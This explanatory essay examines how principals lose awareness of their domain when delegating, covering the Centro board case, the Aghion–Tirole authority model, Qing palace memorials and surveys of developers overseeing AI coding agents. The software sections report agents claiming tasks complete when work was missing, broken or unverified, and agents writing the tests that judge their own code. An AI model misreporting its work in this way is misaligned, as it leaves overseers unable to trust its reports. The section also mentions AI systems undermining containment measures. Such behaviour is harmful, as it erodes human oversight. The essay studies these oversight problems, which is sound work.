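# How principals lose sight of their own domain when they delegate to capable advisers

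## What a principal can lose while keeping the right to decide

People who hold power usually delegate some of the work that comes with it. Rulers govern through ministers, company boards rely on managers, and software engineers now hand much of their programming to AI agents that plan a task, write the code and run it with little supervision. Economists call the person or group that delegates the *principal*. Principals normally keep the right to make the final decision, but they can slowly lose the knowledge they need to decide well, without anyone intending it. Studies of royal courts, regulators, aircraft cockpits and, more recently, software teams describe versions of this loss.

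On 6 September 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian owner of shopping centres, met to approve the group's accounts for the year to 30 June. Managers had prepared the accounts, the audit firm PwC had cleared them, and the directors voted them through. The accounts reported about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and omitted guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion that the group had given for an associated company since June. The corporate regulator sued, and in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found that all seven directors had fallen short of the care the law demands. The judge also called them "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" and noted that nobody had suggested dishonesty. On the same day that they approved accounts reporting short-term debt as long-term, the directors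 had agreed to postpone one short-term debt, a bank loan to the group's retail arm, from the end of that month to March 2008.

### The parties and their powers

Centro's directors had delegated the accounts to an *adviser*, the finance staff. An adviser is any agent, human or AI, to whom the principal delegates work, analysis or recommendations. An *intermediary* is any person or thing that carries information from the domain to the principal, such as a private secretary, a chief financial officer, a summary page or a software dashboard. One party often fills both roles. Centro's finance staff prepared the accounts and also wrote the monthly papers that told the board about the group's borrowing, so the directors saw the staff's work largely through the staff's own reports.

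In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what gets decided, which depends on who has the information. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. They argue that she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because her own uninformed choice would probably turn out worse. They measure how closely the two want the same things by *congruence*, the chance that what the subordinate prefers is also what the principal would prefer if informed.

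A principal who wants to check on an adviser needs an *independent channel*, a source of information about the domain that the adviser does not write, select or summarise. Petitions sorted by a king's chamberlain are not an independent channel. The king can gain one by hearing petitioners in person, but he loses it if the chamberlain starts deciding who is admitted.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

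The principal loses what aviation researchers call *situational awareness*. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the idea in work on pilots, divided it into three levels. Perception is noticing the facts that matter, comprehension is understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projection is foreseeing what will happen next. Each higher level depends on the ones below it but does not follow automatically from them. A pilot can read the fuel gauge correctly, fail to connect it with a strengthening headwind, and so not realise that the airport is out of reach.

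Endsley's levels apply in a throne room as well as a cockpit, even though events at court unfold over months and people can argue for years about what they meant. If a king's northern province sends half its usual grain, perception is knowing that the grain came up short, which requires that somebody counted it and told him. Comprehension is knowing whether the cause was drought, theft or a governor feeding a private army. Projection is seeing that in a drought the garrison will go hungry by March, and that with a disloyal governor the king might have no loyal garrison by then. A king with an able minister can sign a sensible order about tax relief while knowing only that the grain was short.

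At Centro the facts reached the board. Every month the directors received a schedule of the group's loans, with the amounts drawn and the average time to repayment, which varied between 3 and 4.7 years during 2006 and 2007. Mr Hullah, the expert witness on whom the directors relied, thought a reader would infer from such a figure that the group had no immediate problem with short-term debt. But loans can average four years to repayment even when a very large sum is due within months. A note in the accounts gave the rule for classifying the loans: a debt is current, or short-term, unless the group has an unconditional right to put off payment for at least twelve months. Hullah found its plain meaning "quite clear". The directors had the loan schedule and the rule in separate papers, and they did not apply the rule to the loans. This was a failure of comprehension more than of perception. It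 also prevented projection, since a board that has not registered how much debt falls due within the year has little reason to ask what happens if the lenders refuse to renew it.

Charles Prince, chief executive of Citigroup from 2003 to 2007, also did not know how much mortgage risk the bank's own investment bankers were loading onto its books, according to the trade publication HousingWire. Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, that a report of $40 billion in top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if the remark is true, knowing the figure would have done him little good, because he would have relied on the credit rating to judge the risk.

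For an engineer who supervises AI agents, perception is knowing which files an agent changed and which commands it ran. Engineers can lose even this when they stop watching. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers at work and found that many of them left the agent running and turned to something else. Comprehension is knowing why the code works and how it fits the rest of the system. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Half admitted that, to avoid a slow rewrite, they sometimes approved code that they only partly understood. Some 46% were uneasy about being responsible for code that they couldn't fully follow or that no longer felt like their own. In a smaller survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users named the erosion of their own understanding of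 the codebase as a leading concern. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they don't measure how much understanding anyone has lost, but they do show that many developers approve code they know they don't fully understand.

For the engineer, projection means foreseeing what the agent will do next and what the next change will break. This gets harder after an absence. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a developer who returns to a running agent and has to rebuild all three levels from scrolling transcripts. Of the 45 working sessions analysed in the paper, 42% spanned more than a day.

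The situational awareness at stake in delegation is the principal's awareness of the domain. AI researchers also use the phrase for an AI system's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or the setting in which it operates (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) grades that ability in five levels, from a model's recognition that it is a language model to its prediction of its own behaviour.

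### Four tests

Endsley measured pilots' awareness by freezing a flight simulator without warning, blanking the displays and asking what was going on. Nobody can freeze a kingdom or a company, but four questions do a similar job:

1. Can the principal say what is happening in the domain?
2. Can the principal explain why?
3. Can the principal predict what comes next?
4. Can the principal check a report without the adviser's help?

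A principal fresh from a briefing can pass the first two questions by reciting it. Prediction is a little harder to fake because events show whether it was right, but a principal can borrow an adviser's forecast as easily as an explanation. The last question therefore matters a lot. To pass it, the principal needs an independent source of information and enough skill to interpret it, but checking a single report is enough if the principal chooses which one.

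Centro's board had an outside auditor, a formally independent channel that in practice ran through management, the board's adviser. Hullah said that auditors usually take their corrections to management, and that the audit committee hears about them only if management disagrees or refuses to make the change. After Centro had sent its preliminary results to the stock exchange, someone found a mistake in them about this very question, the classification of liabilities. The final accounts corrected it, but neither management nor PwC told the directors. Middleton thought that the news, had they received it, should have prompted them to ask what the error was and how it had happened.

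In software, the report a developer needs to check often says only "done". In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim completion when parts of the work were missing or broken. Khan and K S searched the logs of their 45 sessions for tasks that an agent had marked complete after editing code. In 186 of 322 cases (57.8%), they found no verification between the edit and the claim. Some of that work was surely fine, and somebody may have tested it later, but a developer who accepts such claims without checking them fails the fourth test whatever the quality of the code.

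### Betrayal, lost office and sensible ignorance

A principal can lose sight of their domain even when every adviser is loyal. Betrayal is a separate problem, since a king may read every dispatch correctly and still lose to a general with more troops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction for AI between *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines the measures meant to contain it, and *passive* loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions. In practice, lost awareness makes betrayal easier to carry out and slower to discover, because a principal who cannot judge the work cannot tell a loyal adviser from a treacherous one.

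A principal can lose awareness without losing authority, or the reverse. A deposed monarch may understand the realm better than the usurper does. Centro's directors lacked awareness but kept all their powers. They could have refused to approve the accounts, or asked for a one-page list of debts by due date. As Middleton observed, "A board can control the information it receives". This matters for rules that require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve what an automated system does. Such a rule protects that person's formal authority, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that having an overseer in place does not make the oversight reliable.

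Lost awareness is harder to distinguish from sensible ignorance. A principal who tried to know every detail would gain nothing by delegating. The Centro directors made this argument. Producing the annual statements had involved 65 documents and more than 3,000 pages, and Hullah thought it unreasonable to expect part-time directors to engage in "micro management" of the disclosures. Middleton accepted much of this. Directors may leave the books and the daily running of the company to others, and the law does not require "infinite knowledge or ability". But they must keep a basic understanding of the business, stay familiar with its finances and question what they read. The volume of paper did not excuse them, since they could have asked for less or taken more time.

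The ruling is clear about what directors owe, but it is weaker evidence of what people in their position can manage, because Middleton also accepted that it may be rare for such a director to catch a breach of accounting standards. A workable rule is that a principal can sensibly not know a detail so long as they would recognise that it mattered and could find it. An engineer need not read every line an agent writes, and 69% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up. One developer whom Park and colleagues quote leaves most of the code to the agent but reserves "the tricky architectural decisions", reasoning that making them forces a person to understand what the agent is building. That developer chooses what not to know, unlike the half who approve code they cannot follow because rewriting it would take too long.

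### Why a loyal adviser is enough

Centro's trouble began when Australia adopted new accounting standards that classified debts differently from the old ones, and nobody told the audit committee about the difference. Middleton thought that the people managing the changeover should have spotted it and told the committee. An adviser can make an oversight like that without any ill will, and a principal who counts on the adviser to notice things will miss it too.

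A principal can lose touch with the domain even faster when the adviser is loyal. Suppose the principal would approve nineteen in twenty of the adviser's proposals after inspecting them. Each inspection takes an afternoon and rarely changes the outcome, so the principal reasonably does fewer. But the inspections were also how the principal kept up with the domain, and the principal loses that benefit without having considered it. A considerate adviser may speed up the loss further by sparing a busy principal the tedious parts of the work.

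Congruence between adviser and principal depends on what the principal would want *if informed*, but an uninformed principal cannot say what that is. Even the most devoted adviser therefore has to guess, and the principal has no basis for correcting proposals built on those guesses.

A principal's lost awareness of the domain may do no visible harm while the adviser stays competent, loyal and in post. Aghion and Tirole even identify a benefit of delegation, which is that subordinates with more real authority show more initiative, and the principal may well get better proposals than close control would have produced. The lost awareness starts to do harm when the adviser errs, leaves or acquires other interests, and by then the principal is poorly placed to notice.

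Five mechanisms cause the loss, and they tend to reinforce one another. Principals with good advisers stop checking the advice they get, intermediaries come to control what the principal sees, and reports lose content on their way up. Expertise moves to the people under supervision or to outside contractors, and the principal's unused skills decay.

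## Why a principal with a good adviser stops checking

Checking an adviser's work takes time, and the better the adviser, the less often a check changes the decision. Aghion and Tirole modeled this trade-off mathematically, with a principal who decides how much to investigate a question herself while an adviser investigates it too. In their model, a sensible principal leaves much of the investigation to a capable adviser who wants roughly what she wants. This makes her better off, but it also leaves her badly placed if his interests later change.

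### The model

The principal and the adviser can carry out one of several projects, or do nothing and earn nothing. At first the projects all look alike. One would suit the principal best and earn her a profit of B, and one, possibly the same one, would suit the adviser best. At least one would do so much damage that neither would pick a project without knowing more.

Both now investigate. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser's probability of learning is e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, at a cost that climbs ever more steeply, and g(E) stands for the principal's cost. Three things can then happen:

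- The principal is informed. She picks her own best project and earns B, whatever the adviser proposes.
- The principal is uninformed but the adviser is informed. He proposes the project he likes best and she approves it. On average it earns her α·B, where α is their congruence, a number between 0 and 1.
- Neither is informed. The adviser admits as much, and they do nothing.

A principal who cannot judge a proposal has good reason to rubber-stamp it, because the proposal is worth α·B on average, while refusing it earns nothing and picking blindly risks disaster. She keeps formal authority, but the adviser has real authority over whatever she decides uninformed. Aghion and Tirole note an exception when the adviser can prove his facts and one of the plausible projects would lose her money. She can then withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules that project out.

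Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the principal's expected payoff:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

To find her best E, compare what a little more of it brings with what it costs. Being informed earns her B, where relying on the adviser would have earned her e·α·B on average, so the gain is (1 − α·e)·B. She should keep investigating until the cost of a further unit of E, written g′(E), has risen to match that gain:

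(1 − α·e)·B = g′(E)

Her choice therefore depends on the product α·e. She still gains a lot by investigating for herself if her adviser is able but has different interests, or if he shares her interests but seldom learns anything. When he is both able and like-minded, α·e approaches 1 and she gains almost nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose B is 1, the cost of effort is E²/2, α is 0.8, and the adviser's e is given. (Aghion and Tirole assume a cost that rises more steeply near certainty, but E²/2 keeps the arithmetic short.) The principal's best E is then 1 − α·e.

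| Situation | e | α | E | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak adviser | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Strong adviser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Strong adviser, interests change, principal unaware | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Strong adviser, interests change, principal aware | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

When a strong adviser replaces a weak one, the principal cuts her own chance of being informed by two-thirds, and her payoff rises by half. She would be worse off if she went back to checking everything.

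Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, but in practice an adviser can acquire a new patron, a new ambition or a different view of the job. If α falls to 0.3 and the principal doesn't change E, her payoff drops to 0.44, which is less than she got with the weak adviser. If she knew about the change, she would raise E to 0.73 and get 0.54. With the weak adviser, the same fall in α would have lowered her payoff only from 0.51 to 0.50, because she was doing most of the work herself.

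In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project, and the principal discovers a disagreement only when she has investigated too. She and the strong adviser are both informed in about 25 of 100 decisions. They disagree in 5 of those before the change and nearly 18 afterwards. If she keeps count, she should become suspicious quite soon, although two or three bad proposals go through for every one she catches. But an E of 0.28 is still a good deal of checking. With an adviser for whom α and e are both 0.95, her best E is just under 0.1. If α then fell to 0.3, she would catch six or seven unwelcome proposals in every 100 decisions and approve about 60 others.

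The principal could also look at results, but in the simplest version of the model, a project that suits only the adviser earns her zero rather than a loss, and a missed opportunity is hard to see in the accounts. Not checking is the right choice until congruence changes, but because she doesn't check, she misses most of the evidence that it has changed.

### What gives the adviser real authority

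Aghion and Tirole weigh this loss of control against the adviser's initiative. He works because he hopes to get his favourite project approved. An informed principal overrules him whenever they disagree, which wastes his work. So the less she investigates, the harder he tries, which gives her still less reason to investigate.

Several ordinary features of organisations also discourage a principal from checking, and the most familiar is overload. A principal with many subordinates finds each further inquiry harder, so she knows less about what any of them is doing. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm that chooses the number of subordinates to maximise its profits will always take on more than the superior can comfortably oversee. She might do better to promise her staff that she won't check on them, but they would not believe her. They do believe that she is too busy to check when she has too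 much work.

Urgency makes a principal check less. If she can investigate only after a proposal arrives, each day she spends on it loses a day's profit, so the shorter the project's useful life, the less closely she looks. If her interests and the adviser's are congruent enough, she approves it without looking. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report, as may have happened at Centro.

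Good measures of performance also shift authority to the adviser. A bonus for results makes the adviser work harder, and because it comes out of the principal's profit, it leaves her with less to gain from her own inquiries. At General Electric in the 1980s, head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Having several principals can produce a similar effect, since each owner who shares in the profit is tempted to leave the investigating to the others. But if the owners want different things, each has more reason to investigate for herself.

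Concern for reputation can also lead a superior to defer to her staff. She may let them have their way in small matters, even when she knows better, so that they keep trying. She gives up some control but, unlike a principal who stops checking, remains informed.

An adviser's ability also affects how much he wants the principal to know. In the model, he gains from helping her learn only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of the benefit he gets from his own, where e is his chance of being informed. In the simplest version, her project would give him a fraction α of that benefit, and α was 0.8 in the example. The weak adviser, with an e of 0.2, would therefore gladly help her. The strong one, with an e of 0.9, expects to do better if she remains uninformed, even though their interests coincide four times in five.

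Whether a hands-off principal gets more initiative depends on the work. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, Orzach and Quist (2024) point to Apple's designers, who found Steve Jobs's constant interference motivating even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. In their model, the agent finds an idea and the principal checks whether it is good. If their interests are close, her checking protects him from ideas that would hurt them both, so he tries harder when she pays attention. In this kind of work, a principal who stops checking loses both her own knowledge and some of the agent's effort.

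### A test with playing cards

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested the Aghion–Tirole model on 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair saw 36 cards on a screen. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. Each player's best card also paid the other player 20 or 35 points, depending on the version of the game. Both players chose how hard to search, which set their chance of seeing where every card lay. The player without the right to decide could then recommend a card.

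Uninformed deciders almost always followed the recommendation, and informed ones almost always took their own best card, as the theory predicts. Effort also shifted between versions of the game in the predicted directions. But players with authority consistently searched harder than was worthwhile, and they did not search less in later rounds. Fehr and colleagues think that fear of regret explains much of this. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players without authority did not search at all.

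So people with power may check more than is optimal under the model. But the main game lasted only ten rounds, and players were paid for each one, so it could not show how diligently a supervisor would check after five years of sound recommendations.

### When the adviser can be wrong

The adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model never makes a mistake, because he either knows everything or admits that he knows nothing. Centro's finance staff did neither, and AI systems often give wrong answers without indicating any doubt. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies an adviser that can be wrong. It focuses on a worker who is the AI's principal and also works for an employer.

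The worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and, after doing so, how carefully to check the result. On finding an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. A delegated task succeeds if the AI gets it right, or if the AI gets it wrong and the worker both catches the error and then does the task correctly. Checking takes effort, and each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors. Depending on ability, the worker ends up in one of three regimes:

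- *Manual work*, for people who are quick at the task but poor at spotting the AI's errors.
- *Pure delegation*, with no checking at all, for people who are slow at the task and poor at spotting errors.
- *Verified delegation*, for people who are good enough at spotting errors to make checking worthwhile.

In the basic model, workers do best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a tiny change in ability can switch someone from one to the other. Huang and colleagues also tried a version with a penalty that rises as workers delegate more. The switch then became gradual, but some workers still delegated more than was good for their employer.

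In the basic model, workers over-delegate because they bear the whole effort of doing or checking the task but only part of the damage from a failure. This happens even though nobody in the model is lazy or overestimates the AI. In the paper's illustrative figures, a success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, a failure means a loss of 6 for the worker and 12 for the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

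With those figures, a better AI can also make the result worse. Suppose a worker succeeds 75% of the time, doing the task takes them 1 unit of effort, and they are very bad at spotting AI errors. Working by hand is worth 3.5 to the worker, and delegating to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time is worth 3.1, so the worker does the task. If the employer then buys an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, delegating is worth 3.8 and the worker switches. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

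With these numbers, the employer loses only when the AI's success rate is between about 68%, where the worker switches to unchecked delegation, and about 74%, where the employer breaks even. Above that, unchecked delegation benefits both of them. The employer's loss therefore requires an AI that is cheaper than the worker and somewhat worse. Where AI already does a task better than its supervisor, the output improves when the supervisor stops checking, but the supervisor loses understanding of the work, which neither party's payoff includes.

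Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data from one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. A difference of two cases proves nothing, and they include the example only to show how one could estimate the model's parameters from real data.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal has an AI that sometimes finds her best project and a human agent who investigates less as the AI improves. Suppose the AI decides whenever it finds that project, and the congruence between her interests and the human's is 0.8. In their simplest case, the principal would earn 0.80 with no AI. An AI that finds her best project 37.5% of the time reduces her earnings to 0.69, and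 they return to 0.80 only when it finds the project 75% of the time. She may therefore prefer a less reliable AI than she could have, although economists dispute whether smarter agents are worse for principals in general.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recounts an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed alert. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described fitting their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, roughly as a rational principal would. But some had let their checking slip without noticing, and one started checking again only after an AI cited a nonexistent article.

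Paying reviewers to stay vigilant gets more expensive as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and the reviewer earns a bonus only for errors caught. The bonus has to cover 100 minutes of work if one output in ten is wrong, and about four working weeks if one in a thousand is.

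People also turn to quicker checks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but the agent wrote the plan, and if it also wrote the tests, the developer has no independent check on its work.

### What the models leave out

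Aghion and Tirole's basic model and Huang and colleagues' basic model both assume that the principal knows how good the adviser is. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension, and over-delegation gets worse when workers overestimate the AI. If the worker in the example above believed that an AI succeeded 70% of the time when it actually succeeded 65% of the time, they would delegate to it and lower the success rate to 65%.

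In both models, knowledge is also useful only for the current task. But a principal keeps up with the domain through inspections, so she has more reason to check than either model accounts for.

The most serious omission in both models is that skill decays with disuse. In either model, a principal who has not checked anything for years can start again as easily as before. Aghion and Tirole mention that a superior may get better at monitoring her subordinates with experience, but they do not consider what happens if she stops. Huang and colleagues say that they leave out learning and deskilling.

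In the worked example, when α fell to 0.3, noticing the change raised the principal's payoff by 0.10, from 0.44 to 0.54. Suppose that years of relying on the strong adviser have made it twice as hard for her to become informed. Her best response to the change is now to raise E from 0.28 to only 0.37, which improves her payoff by less than 0.01.

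## Court advisers who controlled what the ruler saw

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can always put in more effort to learn more. Many rulers could not, because the people they needed to check on also managed their paperwork and appointments. An adviser who controls access can make independent inquiry so slow and awkward that the ruler gives up. A busy ruler will welcome an adviser who decides who gets an audience, puts reports in order, comments on them and drafts replies for him to sign, but these tasks also let the adviser shape what the ruler learns without lying.

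Some rulers saw the danger and set up ways to bypass their officials. The Manchu emperors of the Qing dynasty, who ruled China from 1644 to 1912, left an unusually full record of the results.

### How reports reached the Qing throne

A provincial governor wrote to the emperor in a *memorial*, a formal report or request. A routine memorial carried his seal of office, and the imperial post took it to a Transmission Office outside the palace. According to The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential*, staff in the relevant ministry read each memorial and passed it to their minister, and it reached the emperor with a recommendation and a draft reply attached. Clerks wrote these drafts by following instructions that anticipated thousands of details and left little room for anyone to frame a decision differently, according to *Monarchs and Ministers* (Bartlett, 1991), a history of the highest Qing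 council.

So many people read each report that no single official could easily suppress it. But for the same reason, a governor would hesitate to write anything that might offend a powerful colleague, and the emperor mostly saw questions that his officials had already answered.

Emperors also had censors, who reported on the failings of other officials and could write to the throne in secret. This was meant to give the emperor a source of information independent of his advisers, but such a source is of little use if the people reporting don't know much. *Corpse Admonition* (Chan, 2017) explains that most censors picked up their news of the provinces as hearsay in the capital, and that some told their colleagues what they had reported. Emperors also suspected censors of serving factions.

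### A private line to the emperor

The Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, began exchanging private letters, which historians call *palace memorials*, with officials he trusted. *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty* (Elliott 2001) describes how they worked. The official had to write the letter himself. His own courier, usually a bondservant of his household, carried it to the capital in a locked box or a sealed envelope and handed it in at the threshold of the inner palace. The emperor read it, wrote his answer on it in red ink and sent it back, and no ministry saw the letter or drafted the reply.

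The emperors used private letters to keep matters confidential and preserve their freedom of action, since a decision made in a private letter set no precedent that officials could later hold them to. Speed was not the reason, because until 1728 routine memorials tended to reach the capital sooner than private letters.

Elliott found palace memorials in Manchu from before 1693, the year to which historians used to date the first ones. In 1679 Kangxi sent a personal messenger with a secret order for the general at Mukden, the old Manchu capital, to find out whether the region had gold, silver, copper, tin or lead worth mining. Elliott also tentatively counts a letter from January 1674 as a palace memorial. In it, the director of the palace storehouses listed what servants had taken, saying the emperor had ordered it: eighty ermine pelts, forty taels of silver, a copper basin and so on. Elliott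 wonders why an emperor would want such a mundane list. The emperor may have wanted it to catch servants who invented orders, since only he knew which ones he had given.

Late in his reign, Kangxi heard rumours about his son Yinreng, the crown prince, and asked certain officials to write to him privately about the prince's conduct. The officials no longer had to fear that colleagues would report them, and their letters described a young man out of control. Kangxi disowned him. The emperor had probably learned things that no ministry would have put in a routine memorial. But secrecy also protects informants who slander, and it prevents the accused from seeing and answering the charges.

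Sealed boxes stopped other officials from editing reports, but they didn't guarantee candour, because the writers still wanted to please the emperor. In 1689, while Kangxi toured the south, a grand secretary named Isangga reported from Beijing that the emperor's tax relief for Shandong province had delighted everyone, that people said he had surpassed the sage kings of legend, and that the lantern festival had passed without fire or theft. Kangxi wrote only "Acknowledged" on the letter, as he did on seven of Isangga's ten other surviving letters.

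### From four letters a week to thirty-seven

At first only a few Manchu officials could send palace memorials. After 1693 Kangxi extended the privilege to some others, including bondservants and his own sons, and about ten years later to ordinary Chinese officials. His son, the Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, went much further. The World of Chinese counts about 2,500 confidential letters in Kangxi's last thirteen years and more than 25,000 in Yongzheng's thirteen-year reign, or about four a week rising to thirty-seven. Elliott's counts of surviving documents are higher, at about 10,000 for all of Kangxi's long reign and 33,000 for Yongzheng's, but show the same steep growth.

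Yongzheng boasted that he read and answered 60 memorials a day. The surviving palace memorials from his reign average only about seven a day. Unless most of them are lost, he must have been counting other papers or remembering his busiest days. He still worked hard, and wrote frank replies, some of them several pages long. He told one official that the man was mediocre and was on trial in his post because the emperor had found nobody better. The correspondence taught Yongzheng a great deal about the people who governed for him.

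Yongzheng's way of working also made his decisions hard to track. Bartlett found that he often wrote a decision on a memorial and sent it back to the provinces without leaving any record in the capital. He also used names inconsistently, so one thing might have several names or share its name with something else. She ended up keeping a card file headed "Yung-cheng chaos", after an older spelling of his name. An emperor who cannot remember what he told a governor depends on whoever kept a copy, and Yongzheng's senior officials soon found ways to keep track.

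The Grand Council, which took over this work, began as a small private staff. In the 1720s Yongzheng gathered a few trusted men, at first a younger brother and two senior Chinese officials, to arrange money and supplies for his wars. They also helped him answer his secret letters. According to Elliott, the council was the government's leading decision-making body by the 1730s. From 1730 its clerks kept copies of nearly all the correspondence that passed through it, and it eventually took over the delivery of palace memorials.

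Earlier emperors had created the palace memorial system to avoid summaries and ready-made replies. Under the next emperor, Qianlong, who reigned from 1735 to 1796, councillors and their clerks read the memorials, summarized them and proposed replies. Qianlong's comments were usually short and routine, whereas his father, Yongzheng, had written pages. The number of memorials also kept rising. Judging by Elliott's estimates, those in Manchu alone went from about 520 a year under Yongzheng to about 800 under Qianlong. By the nineteenth century, palace memorials had almost entirely replaced routine memorials, which the government abolished in 1901.

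### What the emperor could still do

Bartlett argues that the Grand Council tended to reduce the monarch's independence, and eventually his power, by supervising the flow of documents. In *Communications to the Editor*, an exchange of letters with the historian Norman Kutcher, she complained that he had reported only this half of her view. The other half was that ministers needed the emperor's approval, he needed their cooperation, and each side limited the other. In her words, Qianlong "retained the power to intervene but rarely did so". He approved nearly all of his high ministers' policy recommendations, occasionally amended one, and very rarely rejected one outright.

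The Qianlong emperor did sometimes intervene forcefully. In 1748, after his empress died, and again in 1768, during a panic over sorcery, he launched political campaigns that shook his own officials. Each lasted less than a year, and Bartlett points out that the government also had to run in all the other years.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether a ruler is rubber-stamping proposals he cannot judge or is well informed, with ministers who propose only what they know he will accept. A better test would be how often Qianlong read the original letter after seeing the summary, and how often he found that the two differed. He could have compared them, because the officials still wrote their own letters and the palace kept the originals.

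Some historians think the council made the emperors stronger. *The Grand Council of the Ch'ing dynasty* (1985) describes it as an efficient tool of autocracy that worked under the emperor's direct supervision and enabled the Qing rulers to expand their powers. This view has some merit, since no emperor could have run several distant wars without a staff. But a staff can increase a ruler's power while reducing what he sees for himself. Qianlong could issue more orders about more places than his grandfather, yet know less about each place at first hand.

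By the end of Qianlong's reign, many officials believed that his favourite, Heshen, had usurped imperial power. After Qianlong died in 1799, his son the Jiaqing emperor punished Heshen and promised to hear criticism more freely. Hong Liangji, a minor official, took him at his word and wrote a letter demanding that Heshen's allies be punished too. Hong did not expect the emperor to read it unless others were already talking about it, so he circulated it among friends and sent it to one of the emperor's brothers. Jiaqing was furious and exiled him, then pardoned him within months. Chan cites research by Lin Qian and Ju Hua, who found that for the next ten years no censor mentioned corrupt officials or political scandals. The emperor had cut off this criticism himself by punishing Hong; no minister had blocked the censors' reports.

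The growing number of letters helps explain why the clerks who handled the Qing emperors' private channel became the new gatekeepers, but it was only one cause. Kangxi could answer four letters a week without help, and the copying and summarising came after the number had multiplied. On Douban, a Chinese book site, the publisher's description of Bartlett's book lists "the tripling of paperwork" alongside secrecy, distant wars and the manipulation of communications. The council began as a war office, and it might have become powerful even if the letters had stayed few. Yongzheng's habits suggest that record-keeping matters as much as volume. Even when there are few letters, somebody has to keep track of them, and if the ruler won't, someone else will gain influence by doing it.

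### Kings who repeated what they were told

The last Merovingians are well known as puppet kings. Their dynasty had ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, since the fifth century. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, described them in the early ninth century. In his account, the king had long hair, a beard, a title and one country estate with a small income. The *mayor of the palace*, who managed the royal household, governed the kingdom and paid the king whatever allowance he saw fit. If Einhard is right, the king spoke for the mayor when he received ambassadors from his throne, giving them answers that had been "suggested to him, or even imposed upon him".

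Einhard had a political reason to portray the Merovingians this way, because he was writing at the court of the family that had taken their throne. In 751 the mayor Pippin the Short, Charlemagne's father, deposed the last Merovingian, Childeric III, and made himself king. Brittain (2025) points out the abrupt shift from accounts of the sixth and seventh centuries, which are full of murderous, scheming Merovingians, to Einhard, who presents them as feeble two generations after the dynasty ended. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, argues that commentators from Einhard onwards have interpreted the events of those years through their own constitutional concerns. Fox (2023), in *Regibus solo nomine regnantibus*, traces the same bias through later historians, who adopted the winners' point of view.

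People who lived before the takeover saw the mayors differently. A Frankish chronicle from the 720s describes them as strong men who would keep the peace under a legitimate Merovingian king, and gives little hint that one family of mayors was about to replace him.

Einhard also mocked the kings for travelling by ox-cart. In a chapter on Merovingian law, the historian Ian Wood explains that they were copying the governors of late Roman provinces, who travelled this way so that petitioners could reach them. If Wood is right, Einhard took one of the few ways the king could hear from people without going through his advisers and presented it as a sign of his helplessness.

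The kings also heard lawsuits. *'Placita' and the settlement of disputes in later Merovingian Francia* (Fouracre, 1986) examines the formal records of disputes settled before the king. They make up 24 of the 87 Frankish documents from the seventh and early eighth centuries in the standard printed collection, and more than two-thirds of them survive as originals. All concern property, usually land. A king who sits through such cases learns from the rivals themselves which nobles are acquiring land, and from whom.

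These records are better evidence than Einhard, because nobody wrote them to explain why a dynasty fell. But they don't prove that the king understood or decided the cases. Fouracre warns that the formal record may not match what happened. If a mayor had told the king what to say, the document would probably look the same.

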